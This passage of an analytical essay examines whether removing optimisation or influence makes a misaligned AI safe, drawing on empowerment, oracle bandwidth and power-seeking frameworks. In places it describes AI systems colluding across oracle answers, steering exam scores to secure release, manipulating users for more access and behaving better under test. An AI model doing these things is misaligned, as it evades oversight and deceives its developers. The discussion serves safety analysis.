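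AlphaGo Zero is an optimiser on all of these definitions. During a game it runs a tree search, exploring possible continuations and favouring those likely to win. The game tends towards a win whatever the opponent does, which is the robustness Flint asks for. Its score in bits varies enormously with the baseline. Random moves would beat another random player about half the time, so such a win is worth about one bit. Beating a professional is worth many more, because random moves would almost never do it. But AlphaGo Zero optimises only on the board, and does nothing to stop somebody switching it off mid-game.

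A language model that continues ordinary text is harder to classify. If somebody changes "Paris" to "Rome" halfway through a story about a trip to Paris, the model will normally go on writing about Rome. In this respect it resembles Flint's example of a satellite, which stays in whatever new orbit a push puts it into. But if somebody changes a few words in the middle of a line of verse, a capable model will usually still end the line with a rhyme, so the rhyme is a small target that survives the disturbance.

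The model can also continue the words of someone with a goal. Suppose a prompt introduces a salesman determined to sell a particular van. The customer raises objections and changes the subject, and in each reply the model has the salesman bring the conversation back to the van. The conversation heads for a sale despite these disturbances, so it meets Flint's definition, at least weakly. It is also what Flint calls *retargetable*, meaning that a tiny change to the system gives it a new target. Changing "van" to "motorbike" in the prompt makes the salesman try to sell a motorbike instead.

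The model can simulate a van salesman without wanting to sell vans. Its parameters need not contain that goal, and the simulated goal disappears when the conversation ends. Simulating a ruthless character does not make a model misaligned in its own aims, just as writing a murderer's dialogue does not make a novelist a murderer. But if the model's outputs can affect anything outside the conversation, simulated pursuit of a goal can have the same effects as real pursuit. A customer who pays for a van has bought one in either case. The strength of the simulated pursuit depends on how well the model can work out what an effective salesman would say, whether or not the model has the goal itself.

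### Planning inside a forward pass

Chin doubted that classifiers optimise, since they do a single forward pass. That would be a good reason if one pass were too simple to contain any look-ahead. There is now direct evidence on this point, some of it from games. Ma and Rui (2026) report in *Where's the Plan?* that Jenner and colleagues (2024) found mechanistic evidence that a chess-playing network had learned to look ahead, meaning that its internal computation takes account of later moves before it outputs the next one.

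The best-known evidence for language models concerns rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found internal activity that represented "rabbit" before the model had begun the second line. When they suppressed this activity, the model ended the line with other rhymes such as "habit" much more often, and changed the middle of the line to fit. When they injected a representation of "green", the model could end the line with "green" even though it doesn't rhyme.

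This is better evidence than finding the word "rabbit" inside the model. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could easily predict its later outputs, but nobody would say it plans. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes it to write both that word and earlier words that prepare for it. The "rabbit" experiment meets both conditions. However, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that the experiment covers a small number of examples from one closed model and that outsiders cannot repeat it.

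Maar and colleagues ran a simpler version on 23 open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 1,050 first lines in ten rhyme families, then changed the internal activity of each of the 23 models at a single point near the end of the line to push it from one family to another. One model had followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When pushed towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers also took second lines that the models had written normally, removed the last word and the whole first line, and had the models supply the missing last word. All the models chose the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words in the line had prepared for it. The researchers conclude that this kind of planning is universal, even in models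 with 1 billion parameters.

Two other 2026 studies found much less planning. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest task, a model had to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" rather than "a", because the next word would be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, but fewer when the researchers switched off the activity representing the planned word. On couplets, the larger models managed a perfect rhyme only about 60% of the time without interference, and steering them towards a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time. But the models did little to prepare for the new rhyme, since the words leading up to it did not make it any more likely.

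Ma and Rui tested where in the text the plan is stored. They swapped in internal activity from a couplet with a different rhyme and checked whether the model switched rhymes. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, a swap at the line break changed the rhyme in 63% of samples (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). The same swap had almost no effect in any other model they tested, including Llama-3.1-70B, although a probe could read the coming rhyme at that point. These models seem to keep referring back to the last word of the first line. The main comparison used only five pairs of prompts.

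The studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues could intervene on the last word of the first line as well as on the line break, and changing the word that a model rhymes with may change the rhyme even if the model has not planned a particular ending. Their test of the earlier words is better evidence of planning, but it shows only that preparation happens more than chance would predict. Together, the studies support the view that open models of this size plan inconsistently and only a short distance ahead. In ordinary prose, Ma and Rui's probes predicted a word eight places ahead no better than general word frequencies did. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) likewise reports signs of planning that weaken sharply with distance.

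The results for planned actions were similar. Arghal and colleagues could read GPT-OSS-20B's next move in the maze from its internal activity 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned in text and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before it reasoned, they could read all of its next five moves 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by chance. They did not establish that the model used these plans, since changing its internal activity at a single layer had no effect on its moves.

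None of this sets an upper limit for stronger systems. Planning increased with size in Hanna and Ameisen's models, and they suggest a reason why training on text may produce little of it. The model is given the correct earlier words regardless of what it would have written, so this training penalises it little for failing to prepare. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs has to continue from what it wrote, even if it prepared badly, so this kind of training may favour planning more.

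### Whether "it only predicts" rules out optimisation

"Predicting the next word" describes what a language model was trained to do and what form its output takes, but not what the network computes to produce that output. It therefore doesn't follow that the model cannot be trying to achieve anything, though people often infer this. For example, a model that chooses "an" because it is going to write "accountant" is doing a small amount of planning in order to predict the next word.

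Predicting some texts well may require optimisation. A grandmaster searches for good moves, so a model that could do the same would predict the next move in a game record better than one that could not, and training would favour that ability. Whether a model has learned to search has to be checked for each model, and for most models nobody has done so.

A model that plans nothing within a single pass, and whose every step is a prediction of the next fragment of text, can still be part of a system that optimises. If the model writes down several options, criticises them and chooses one, the search takes place in the text, and each pass does only a small part of it. If the system is also connected to tools and the model sees what happened, it can correct its course, as Flint's builders do when they put back walls that somebody removed overnight.

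It would also be a mistake to infer from these experiments that the models had lasting aims in the world. A plan to end a line with "rabbit" is directed at a word on a page. A developer who wants to call a language model dormant would have to show that it pursues nothing harmful with the prompts and tools it will actually be given. Its training to predict text is weak evidence of that, and becomes weaker with every round of reinforcement learning.

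## What counts as influence on the world

Chin calls a system that optimises strongly but has no influence a sponge. One of Chin's two examples was DALL-E 2, although people asked it for pictures so that they could look at them and use them. Chin acknowledges that people may act on what a system produces, so "no influence" can only mean that the program did not affect the world directly. The claim that isolation makes a misaligned system safe needs a broader definition of influence, because a system can also cause harm through people who use its output.

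### Direct, indirect and unused influence

A system influences some part of the world if a different output from the system would have led to a different state of that part, with everything else up to then unchanged. Where chance plays a role, a change in the probabilities is enough. This is a causal definition, so a close match between outputs and events does not establish influence. Weather forecasts match the weather fairly well, but a program that forecast sun instead of rain would change only how many people carry umbrellas, not whether it rains.

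Influence is direct if the output itself operates something, such as a robot arm or a bank account. It is indirect if a person or another program has to act on the output first, as when a doctor reads an answer and changes a prescription. A model that drafts payments for a clerk to approve has only indirect influence, but the safety of the account depends on how carefully the clerk checks them. If the clerk approves everything, the money leaves the account just as it would if the model had direct influence.

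Comparing what happened with only one alternative can miss a system's influence. If two identical models can each open a valve and both do so, changing either output alone would make no difference, just as removing Filan's chess program made none when an equally good backup was ready to take over. Yet both models clearly have influence on the valve. Under a better test, a system has influence if at least one of its possible outputs would make a difference in at least one circumstance it could meet.

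This test also covers influence that a system has but doesn't use. A model with access to an email account can influence the people in the address book even if it never writes to them. Chin's dormant AI has influence in this sense, which is why the comparison with a deactivated bomb makes sense.

### Affordances and abilities

A model's influence depends on its deployment as well as its abilities. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, use the term *affordances* for the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that are available to a system. They then distinguish what a system can do under different assumptions about its affordances:

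- **Absolute capabilities:** what it could do given any affordances whatever.
- **Contextual capabilities:** what it could do right now, with the affordances it has.
- **Reachable capabilities:** what it could do with its present affordances and any others it could obtain from its present situation.

Conversation is an absolute capability of a chatbot saved in cold storage, but not a contextual or reachable one, because somebody has to load the chatbot before it can say anything. A model's reachable capabilities can exceed its contextual ones. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model such as GPT-4 that can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, which puts six-digit addition within reach because the model could find an online calculator.

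Adding or removing a model's affordances does not change its absolute capabilities. Those capabilities may also grow quickly while the model has very few affordances, as when a language model trains on a fixed body of text and its outputs are used only to calculate its error.

If a system is assumed to have no influence on the world, the capabilities it could gain matter most. A model without internet access may still be able to ask its user to run a script or paste in a web page. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more ways to act, and recommends narrow permissions where a task does require access. For example, a model that answers questions about a database may need permission to read it but not to change it.

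Sharkey and colleagues also count the number of people a system interacts with as part of its affordances. A chatbot with a hundred million users has far more influence than the same chatbot with ten testers, even though the parameters are identical. One of their main recommendations is to audit any decision to expand a system's affordances. This would require many more audits today than in 2022, since developers now routinely give models browsers, accounts and the ability to run code.

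### Empowerment as a measure

A list of a system's tools doesn't show how much influence the system has. The best-known attempt to measure influence comes from artificial life research. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) sought a general score of how good a situation is for an animal or robot. They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as social rank does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. Counting the available actions would not work, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions.

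They used information theory instead. Let A be a sequence of actions and S the state of the agent's sensors afterwards. The *mutual information* I(A; S) is the number of bits that observing S reveals, on average, about which actions the agent took. Empowerment is the largest value this can have under any way of choosing the actions:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

One measure of an agent's influence is the maximum mutual information between its actions and later states, taken over all the ways it could choose its actions. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of the channel from actions to later states. Mutual information alone is symmetric, so it doesn't show which way causation runs. Forecasts and weather share plenty of it, for example, even though forecasts don't cause weather. Capacity is a causal measure because it assumes that the agent can choose its actions freely, so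 it counts only the information that passes from the actions to the later states.

Suppose a controller can send eight commands. Four each open a different valve, and the other four do nothing. There are five distinguishable results, so the controller's empowerment is log₂(5), or about 2.3 bits. It would be 3 bits if all eight commands had different results.

The measure also works for indirect influence. Suppose a model answers yes or no, and a manager follows its advice 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The model then has about 0.53 bits of empowerment over the manager's decision. If the manager follows the advice only half the time, at random, the model has none. If the manager always does the opposite, the model has a full bit, the same as if the manager always obeyed. Distrust therefore gives little protection if the model can predict it, because the model can recommend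 the opposite of what it wants.

Klyubin and colleagues deliberately counted only the influence that an agent can perceive. If you can make a certain neuron fire but never perceive the effect, that ability adds nothing to your empowerment, even though a neurosurgeon might notice the neuron firing. This is reasonable for a measure intended to guide an animal's own behaviour, but it would be a poor measure of danger, since an AI could poison a river without a sensor near it. The same paper allows S to be replaced by any function of the variables downstream of the actions, so we can measure a system's empowerment over a river or a power grid instead of over its own sensors.

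*Active Inference* (2026) makes a related distinction between *objective* empowerment, the control an agent could have in principle, and *subjective* empowerment, the control it believes it has. An agent that underestimates its control, for example by mistaking a live bank account for a simulated one, could do damage without expecting to. It may also overestimate its control and attempt a theft that cannot succeed because the account is simulated. Only objective empowerment limits the harm, although the failed theft would reveal more about the agent's aims than the accidental damage would.

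Empowerment includes unused influence. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls it "a measure of possibility, not actual reward". *Active Inference* points out that an agent's empowerment shrinks once it has preferences, because they narrow the range of actions it might choose. Using this smaller figure might avoid exaggerating the danger from a system that would never use most of its options, but it would be a circular way to judge a misaligned system. It relies on knowing the system's preferences, and isolation is supposed to protect people who don't know those preferences or who know they are bad.

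### How much observation adds to control

The original measure concerns a sequence of actions chosen in advance. An agent that can observe the results as it acts may achieve more, so *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version in which each action can depend on everything that has happened so far.

An older result concerns how much such observation can help. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measured control by how much it reduces *entropy*, which is uncertainty in bits. Something that is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 states has 10 bits of entropy, and something in a known state has none. Blind control, which engineers call open-loop, does the same thing whatever the state, as a handbrake does. Feedback control, or closed-loop, uses a measurement of the state to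 choose what to do. Let X be the initial state of the thing under control and C the state of the controller. Then:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

Here ΔH_closed is the entropy that feedback control removes, ΔH_open is the most that blind control can remove, and I(X; C) is the information the controller has about X. For each bit of that information, feedback can remove at most one more bit of entropy than the best blind control.

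Touchette and Lloyd illustrate this with a two-state system, which we can picture as a switch that is equally likely to be on or off. The controller can flip the switch or leave it alone. If it can't observe the switch, it can't reduce the uncertainty, because the switch is still equally likely to be on or off after a flip. If it can observe the switch, it can flip it only when it is on, so the switch always ends up off and one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy. With a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, the controller gains about 0.53 bits of information and removes the same amount of entropy. A controller that could force the switch off would not need any information.

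A system that knows little about the world can still have a large effect on it, and the bound allows this because the blind-control term can be very large. Suppose a disk holds a million random bits, and anyone who enters the correct 20-bit password can set them all to zero. A controller that guesses blindly succeeds about once in a million attempts, so one guess removes about 1 bit of entropy on average. A controller that knows the 20 bits of the password removes a million bits of entropy.

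This does not break the bound, because Touchette and Lloyd define ΔH_open in their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, as the best blind result from *any* starting distribution. If it meant the best blind result from the actual starting position, the bound would fail. Their definition includes the case in which the controller's fixed guess is the correct password, so the term is already a million bits and the inequality holds. The bound is correct but gives little reassurance, because the world has many passwords.

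The bound also covers only one round of measuring and acting. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the version for many rounds "very weak", since it guarantees only that some strategy obeys the limit, and others may exceed it. Reducing disorder is also only one way of affecting the world, and much of the harm that people fear would increase disorder. An arsonist can leave the contents of a warehouse in a far less predictable state without knowing where every object is.

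### Ten bits or ten million

Limiting what a system can say is more promising than limiting what it knows. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that even a perfectly isolated oracle can affect the world through its answers. One of their proposals is the *low-bandwidth oracle*, which has to choose from a short list of answers its designers consider safe.

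Suppose an oracle can answer only by picking one entry from a list of 1,024. However intelligent it is, it can choose among at most 1,024 futures, one for each answer. (If chance plays a role, each answer leads to a probability distribution over futures, and there are at most 1,024 of these distributions.) Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, one answer carries at most 10 bits. The oracle may search through trillions of plans before it answers, but this only helps it pick a better entry.

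The limit applies to each answer, so the total grows with the number of answers. A million such answers can carry ten million bits, and the number of different sequences the oracle could produce has about three million digits. An ordinary chatbot can convey up to about 8,300 bits in a single reply if it writes 500 fragments of text, each from a vocabulary of 100,000. The reader's response will usually depend on far fewer bits, since most changes of wording don't affect what anyone does.

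Armstrong and O'Rourke consider designers who are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. The designers might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits of the answer and another for the last 5. This works if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. Otherwise the oracles might collude, each giving a half that is harmless alone but dangerous in combination. A single oracle that maximises its total reward over many questions could do the same. To prevent this, Armstrong and O'Rourke require the oracle to maximise only the reward for its next answer. The safety of a short list of answers then depends partly on the oracle's goals, which we can't rely on if it is misaligned.

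The list may also leave out something the oracle can vary, such as the timing of its reply. If the oracle can choose in which second of a minute to reply, it has 60 times as many distinguishable outputs, or 15.9 bits instead of 10. To enforce the limit, a designer has to release every answer after the same delay.

### Bits and stakes

The number of bits limits how finely a system can choose between futures, but not how different those futures are. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a yes-or-no oracle safe because neither answer is likely to lead to its release, but an oracle can do harm without escaping. If the operators of a dam will open the floodgates when the answer is yes, a single bit determines whether the town downstream floods. If the same bit controlled a desk lamp, its effect would be trivial, yet empowerment is 1 bit in both cases.

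A system can also have high capacity when the stakes are low. A digital picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with 24 bits of colour for each pixel, contains about 25 million bits. By this crude count, a program that draws pictures has far more influence than the oracle at the dam. It would still have more if we counted pictures that a viewer could not tell apart as the same picture.

The water supplies most of the flood's energy, and the engineers who built the dam and the officials who decided to act on the oracle's answer did most of the planning. The oracle only selects between results that other people have already made possible. The 20-bit password works the same way. A weak system connected to something powerful can therefore be more dangerous than a strong system that isn't.

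A system can cause harm even if its output carries zero bits. Suppose a faulty automated safety check approves every aircraft part. Its output never varies, so it carries no information and has no empowerment, but installing it still made a difference if inspectors used to reject the bad parts. Filan's bottle cap similarly keeps water in the bottle without choosing anything. Comparing a system's possible outputs only with each other would miss this influence, so we also have to compare them with what would happen without the system.

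A developer therefore needs to estimate the stakes as well as the number of bits. The simplest estimate is how much worse the worst available output would be than no output, given how people and machines will respond. This is much harder to estimate than the number of possible answers, because it depends on the readers as well as the system. Self-fulfilling predictions and deliberate persuasion make it harder still.

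### Channels that nobody designed

In the cases so far, the possible outputs were known, but a physical device may have connections to the outside that nobody has listed. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which a computer searched for electronic circuits by trial and error. It connected ten transistors in different ways through a board of programmable switches, measured what each circuit did, and bred new candidates from the best ones. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steadily repeating signal, in this case one that repeats 25,000 times a second. Oscillators normally use capacitors to set the timing, but the researchers supplied none.

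Ten of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and these signals were steady enough during the two-thousandths of a second that the equipment was measuring. The search had in effect built a radio, with the circuit board's metal tracks serving as the aerial, connected to an open switch with a very high electrical resistance. Holding a hand near one of these circuits raised its output voltage.

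The scoring rule made this possible. Useful oscillation was very unlikely to arise by chance, so to get the search started, the experimenters also rewarded any strong output signal, even noise. Circuits earned this reward by amplifying a broadcast. Nothing in the process was trying to communicate, and the circuits were far too simple to have goals.

Other circuits depended on their surroundings in different ways. Some worked only while the oscilloscope meant to observe them was plugged in, because current flowed to ground through it. Some of the oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. A diagram of the intended circuit would not have shown any of these dependencies. When the researchers simulated one of the successful oscillators, including the stray electrical effects they expected, the simulated version did not oscillate.

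The radio had an unplanned *input*, so it doesn't show that a sealed system can influence the world. But the nearby computers did have an unplanned output. Although nobody had built them as transmitters, their radio waves changed the behaviour of a circuit on another bench. An engineer who listed the computers' outputs from the design would have included the screen and the network socket but left out the radio waves.

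An ordinary language model probably would not do the same. Bird and Layzell's search worked on raw transistors without the usual restrictions that make electronics predictable, and it scored each circuit by its physical behaviour. Digital chips suppress most such physical effects, and training normally rewards a language model for its text, regardless of what the chips emit. The more likely unplanned channels are mundane, such as a log file that another program reads or a shared folder that someone forgot about. They arise for the same reason, which is that a design describes only the connections its designers thought of.

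### What having no influence would require

Strictly, a system has no influence only if what it outputs makes no difference to the probability of anything outside it at any later time, which means its empowerment over the rest of the world is zero. No person or program could read its answers, and its running time and power consumption could not depend on what it computed unless those differences affected nothing else.

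Even testing an AI system gives it some influence on the world. Suppose a company trains a model, runs it on a sealed computer and records only its score on an exam. If the company will release the model after a high score and delete it after a low one, the model's answers determine which happens. A model that understood this could aim for the result it preferred. The company's use of the score gives the model influence over its own future and, through its release, over its users.

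A system that met the strict condition would be useless, so nobody has a reason to build one. Armstrong and O'Rourke try to limit influence rather than remove it altogether. Their low-bandwidth oracle still gives people answers to act on, but from a smaller range.

Every AI that people use therefore has some influence, including DALL-E 2, so a real sponge can at best have little influence. Given the example of the oracle at the dam, "little" can't just mean few bits of output. A developer who calls a misaligned model a sponge has to show that even its worst available output would do no serious harm. That depends on what people will do with the output as well as on how well the model is contained.

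## Combinations of the three factors, and rival lists

Chin's three factors make eight combinations if we treat each factor as present or absent. Chin names three of these combinations and treats a fourth, the misaligned optimiser with influence, as the danger. Every system that people use has some influence, so "no" under influence in the table means too little to do serious harm.

| Aims or tendencies | Strong optimisation | Influence | Chin's name | Example |
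|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | Yes | Yes | None (the danger) | A paperclip maximiser in charge of factories |
| Misaligned | Yes | No | Sponge | A hostile planner on a disconnected computer |
| Misaligned | No | Yes | Dormant | A classifier that learned the wrong features and reads scans in thousands of hospitals |
| Misaligned | No | No | None | A cat classifier with the same kind of fault on a student's laptop |
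| Aligned | Yes | Yes | Aligned | A capable assistant that runs a company as its owners wish |
| Aligned | Yes | No | None | AlphaGo Zero playing against itself in a laboratory |
| Aligned | No | Yes | None | A well-meaning but incompetent assistant that runs a power grid |
| Aligned | No | No | None | An accurate spam filter that nobody has installed |

A single decision can give a misaligned system both optimisation and influence, even though a system with neither looks like the safest kind of misaligned AI because it must gain both to become the dangerous kind. Chin's image classifier is an example of a system with neither, although Chin counts it as a sponge. If a carmaker builds the classifier into a self-driving car, its labels start to affect the brakes, and the car's route planner supplies the search that the classifier lacked. The whole car is now the optimiser, so we would no longer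 learn much from assessing the safety of the classifier alone.

A well-meaning but incompetent system can do great harm, though Chin's claim doesn't cover it because it is aligned. Christiano's apple-buying assistant only bought the wrong fruit, but an equally well-meaning assistant that ran a power grid badly could black out a country. Stronger optimisation would probably make the grid assistant safer, because it would find more of the plans that keep the power on, but it would make a misaligned grid controller more dangerous. So a developer who can't tell whether a failing system is misaligned or just incompetent can't tell whether limiting its optimisation will help.

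The other two unnamed systems do no harm, and their owners may reasonably want to give them more influence. The risk is that the owners are wrong about whether a system is aligned. A sponge that behaves well in tests looks just like an aligned optimiser without influence, and connecting it to the world would create the dangerous combination. A mistake about the spam filter matters much less, since installing a misaligned one would probably just lose some email.

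### The safety argument in premises

The claim that removing one factor makes a misaligned system safe depends on three premises:

1. A catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI requires misalignment, strong optimisation and influence.
2. Developers can remove optimisation or influence from a system, and have done so in this case.
3. Whatever they removed stays removed.

Therefore this system will not cause such a catastrophe. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

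If Premise 1 covers only agents, it is true by definition and no evidence could refute it. Otherwise, a catastrophe from a misaligned system that lacked one of the factors would refute it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this could happen, taken from an earlier International AI Safety Report. In *passive* loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems because they trust the systems or because their competitors are doing so, until the decisions are too complex for anyone to oversee. The systems don't need to seek power or resist anybody. The paper's own review covers only AI that seeks power, so it leaves out passive cases.

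Whether premise 1 holds also depends on the definition of optimisation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider an advanced AI that can't plan and acts only on rules of thumb it learned in training. They argue that it could still seek power, because training selects rules of thumb for being useful, and gaining power is often useful. A catastrophe caused by such an AI would refute premise 1 under Hubinger's definition, which requires an internal search, but not under Flint's, which counts a system that keeps gaining power despite disturbances as optimising, however it does so.

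Some experimental evidence supports the idea that danger needs several conditions together. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), researchers gave AI agents legitimate tasks that they could complete by permitted means. The agents never went out of control at baseline, but did so in 55% of runs when the constraints on them had degraded and an unsafe action was available. Pressure to achieve the goal made this only somewhat more likely. In ten new settings with all three conditions present, agents went out of control in 62% of 250 runs. Having an unsafe action available roughly corresponds to Chin's influence factor, but degraded constraints aren't on Chin's list. The experiment therefore supports the general form of premise 1 better than the three specific factors.

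Premise 2 is false if people only think they have removed a factor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI confined to a sandbox, a closed test environment, can still act through its human operators. The paper's example of having no affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed. But many people with the condition do have an affordance, because they can blink. The journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking one eye. A more defensible premise 2 is that developers have reduced a factor to a level too low for serious harm. Testers could refute this version by finding one output that leads to serious harm when people respond to it as they normally would.

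Premise 3 is about the future, so no test today can establish it, although one system that regained a missing factor would refute it for that system. This might happen if a developer added tools, a user ran a script the system wrote, or the system obtained access itself. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties relevant to loss of control, including *autonomous replication*, a system's ability to copy itself elsewhere without help. Only two of the studies were relevant to replication, and they supported opposite conclusions, so the reviewers rated the evidence "speculative". None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold in real deployments. The models dated from mid-2025 at the latest, and the reviewers doubt that responsible researchers could ever test the most dangerous abilities realistically. The lack of clear evidence against premise 3 therefore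 only weakly supports it.

### Carlsmith's conditions for seeking power

Other researchers have listed different conditions for danger. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) concerns one kind of catastrophe, in which an AI deliberately tries to take over the world. Carlsmith puts the conditions for such an attempt into three groups.

The conditions on agency require that the AI can search for plans, choose one and carry it out. Its behaviour in the case at hand must also actually come from such planning, it must stick to its plan, and its search must include plans for a takeover. The conditions on motivation require that it cares about some outcome in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and be useful. Finally, its incentives must favour a takeover over the best alternative, given everything else it wants.

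Carlsmith separates being able to plan from planning in a particular case, whereas Chin's "optimisation" could mean either. A language model may be able to plan well but answer today's question without planning. Such a model might count as dormant today but not tomorrow, even if its parameters don't change.

In a 2025 revision, Carlsmith illustrates the incentives with an employee who could steal $10 million from her company and has an even chance of getting away with it. Carlsmith lists the considerations without giving a formula, but the simplest way to combine them is that she steals if:

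p(A − H) − (1 − p)F > S

Here p is her chance of success, A is how much she values the money, H is how much she dislikes the lying and stealing needed to get it, F is how bad it would be to fail, and S is how satisfied she would be if she carried on with her job. If A − H is 100, F is 20 and S is 30, she steals if her chance of success is above about 42%. If a pay rise increases S to 60, she steals only if that chance is above about 67%.

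Influence affects p, since a system that can do nothing has no chance of success. But a developer can also make an AI more averse to harmful methods, or give it more of what it wants without a takeover. Carlsmith calls shaping what an AI wants *motivation control* and shaping what it can do *option control*, and points out that societies prevent crime with a mixture of both. If a mixture also works for AI, a developer may not need to remove any factor completely. It works less well for an AI that overestimates its chances, because such an AI might attempt a takeover that is bound to fail and do a lot of damage in the process.

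### Three shorter lists

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, and claim that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe. They conclude that eliminating any one would mitigate "most categories" of loss-of-control risk. Their argument is close to Chin's but more cautious. Their design for a safer AI restricts both affordances and goal-directedness, because agency comes in degrees and they want a second safeguard in case the first fails.

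They define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome in the environment to another, other things being equal. An ordinary classifier trained to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but they say one trained to give double weight to one class does. A tumour detector trained with twice the penalty for missed tumours as for false alarms would therefore be slightly goal-directed. Since even such a slight preference counts, most of the danger must depend on the other two properties and on what the goal is.

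In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre instead lists autonomy (acting independently), generality (competence across many tasks) and intelligence (competence at each task), and argues that the risks are most acute when all three are high. He proposes strict legal liability for the developers of such systems, with milder rules for systems that lack one of the three properties. The milder rules would cover a self-driving car, which is narrow, and a capable, general system that mostly can't act independently. But a system that only answers questions could have little autonomy and still affect the decisions of a hundred million people, so the milder rules might cover some very influential systems.

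Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023), in *AI Systems of Concern*, use "Property X" for a cluster of characteristics that includes agent-like behaviour, long-range planning and *strategic awareness* (an understanding of power and of how to affect outcomes). They admit that the cluster has no agreed definition and that nobody can yet measure it directly, but they expect experts to agree fairly well when rating particular systems. Their ratings run from "none/low" for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, to "high" for Gato. Chin, however, thought Gato did not yet seem to be an optimiser. The two judgements are about slightly different properties, but Matteucci and colleagues credit Gato with planning in every domain it works in, which is hard to reconcile with Chin's view. This is only one system, but it suggests that experts may agree less than Matteucci and colleagues expect.

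They also distinguish a hazard in the system from *exposure*, which is where people deploy it and how far its effects could spread, and *vulnerability*, which is how poorly prepared people are. Exposure is close to influence. Vulnerability has no counterpart among Chin's three factors, although Chin's bow tie includes measures for limiting the damage afterwards.

| List | Conditions | Closest to optimisation | Closest to influence | Main addition |
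|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (2024) | Agency, motivation, incentives | Planning that drives behaviour | Available options and chance of success | Awareness of routes to power; competing motives |
| Bengio and colleagues | Affordances, goal-directedness, intelligence | Goal-directedness with intelligence | Affordances | Knowledge |
| Aguirre | Autonomy, generality, intelligence | Intelligence | Autonomy, but only loosely | Generality |
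| Matteucci and colleagues | Property X with advanced capabilities | Planning and agent-like behaviour | Exposure, treated separately | Strategic awareness; vulnerability |

The last three lists don't include misalignment. Bengio and colleagues expect current training methods to produce misaligned agents, and Matteucci and colleagues think developers must solve alignment before building advanced systems with much of Property X. Aguirre's reason is that many of the dangers, such as extreme concentration of power, would remain even if every system were aligned.

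### AlphaGo Zero with a robot arm

The most important addition in these lists is knowledge of the world. Suppose somebody trains a version of AlphaGo Zero with a faulty scoring rule, so that it tries to capture as many stones as possible instead of trying to win, and gives it a robot arm to place its stones. It is misaligned, searches extremely hard, and has some physical influence, since it can choose among up to 362 moves (361 points on the board, or a pass), or up to about 8.5 bits per move. The program has all three of Chin's factors to some degree, but nobody would expect it to take over the world.

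Premise 1 allows for this, but Chin's list doesn't explain why the program is harmless. Bengio and colleagues note that the world model for Go fits on a page of code containing the game's nine rules. The arm, the room and the people aren't in that model, so the program can't make plans that involve them. In Carlsmith's terms, the program's search doesn't include plans for gaining power, and in Aguirre's terms, the program lacks generality.

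Chin could reply that only optimisation aimed at the outside world should count. The program would then not be a strong optimiser in the relevant sense, and the original AlphaGo Zero would not be a sponge. This would save the three-factor list, but I think listing knowledge separately is clearer, because developers can restrict what a system knows without weakening its search. Developers of medical and scientific AI often do this by limiting training to one field.

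A system doesn't need a world model to cause harm. If an engineer connected one point on a Go program's board to the floodgates of a dam, the program would flood the town downstream whenever it played a stone there. A system does need a world model to *plan* a catastrophe, so world models belong more clearly in Carlsmith's list than in a general list of what makes AI dangerous.

Some plans also require *situational awareness*, a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. An AI might know a great deal about chemistry and politics without knowing that it is a program or that its developers are testing it. It could make harmful plans, but would have no reason to behave better during tests than afterwards. Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness "weakly implausible" on the evidence they reviewed, partly because the tests couldn't distinguish a model's knowledge of itself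 from facts it had memorised. The rating changed with how strictly they scored the studies, so it gives little assurance even about the models of 2025.

### Switches or degrees

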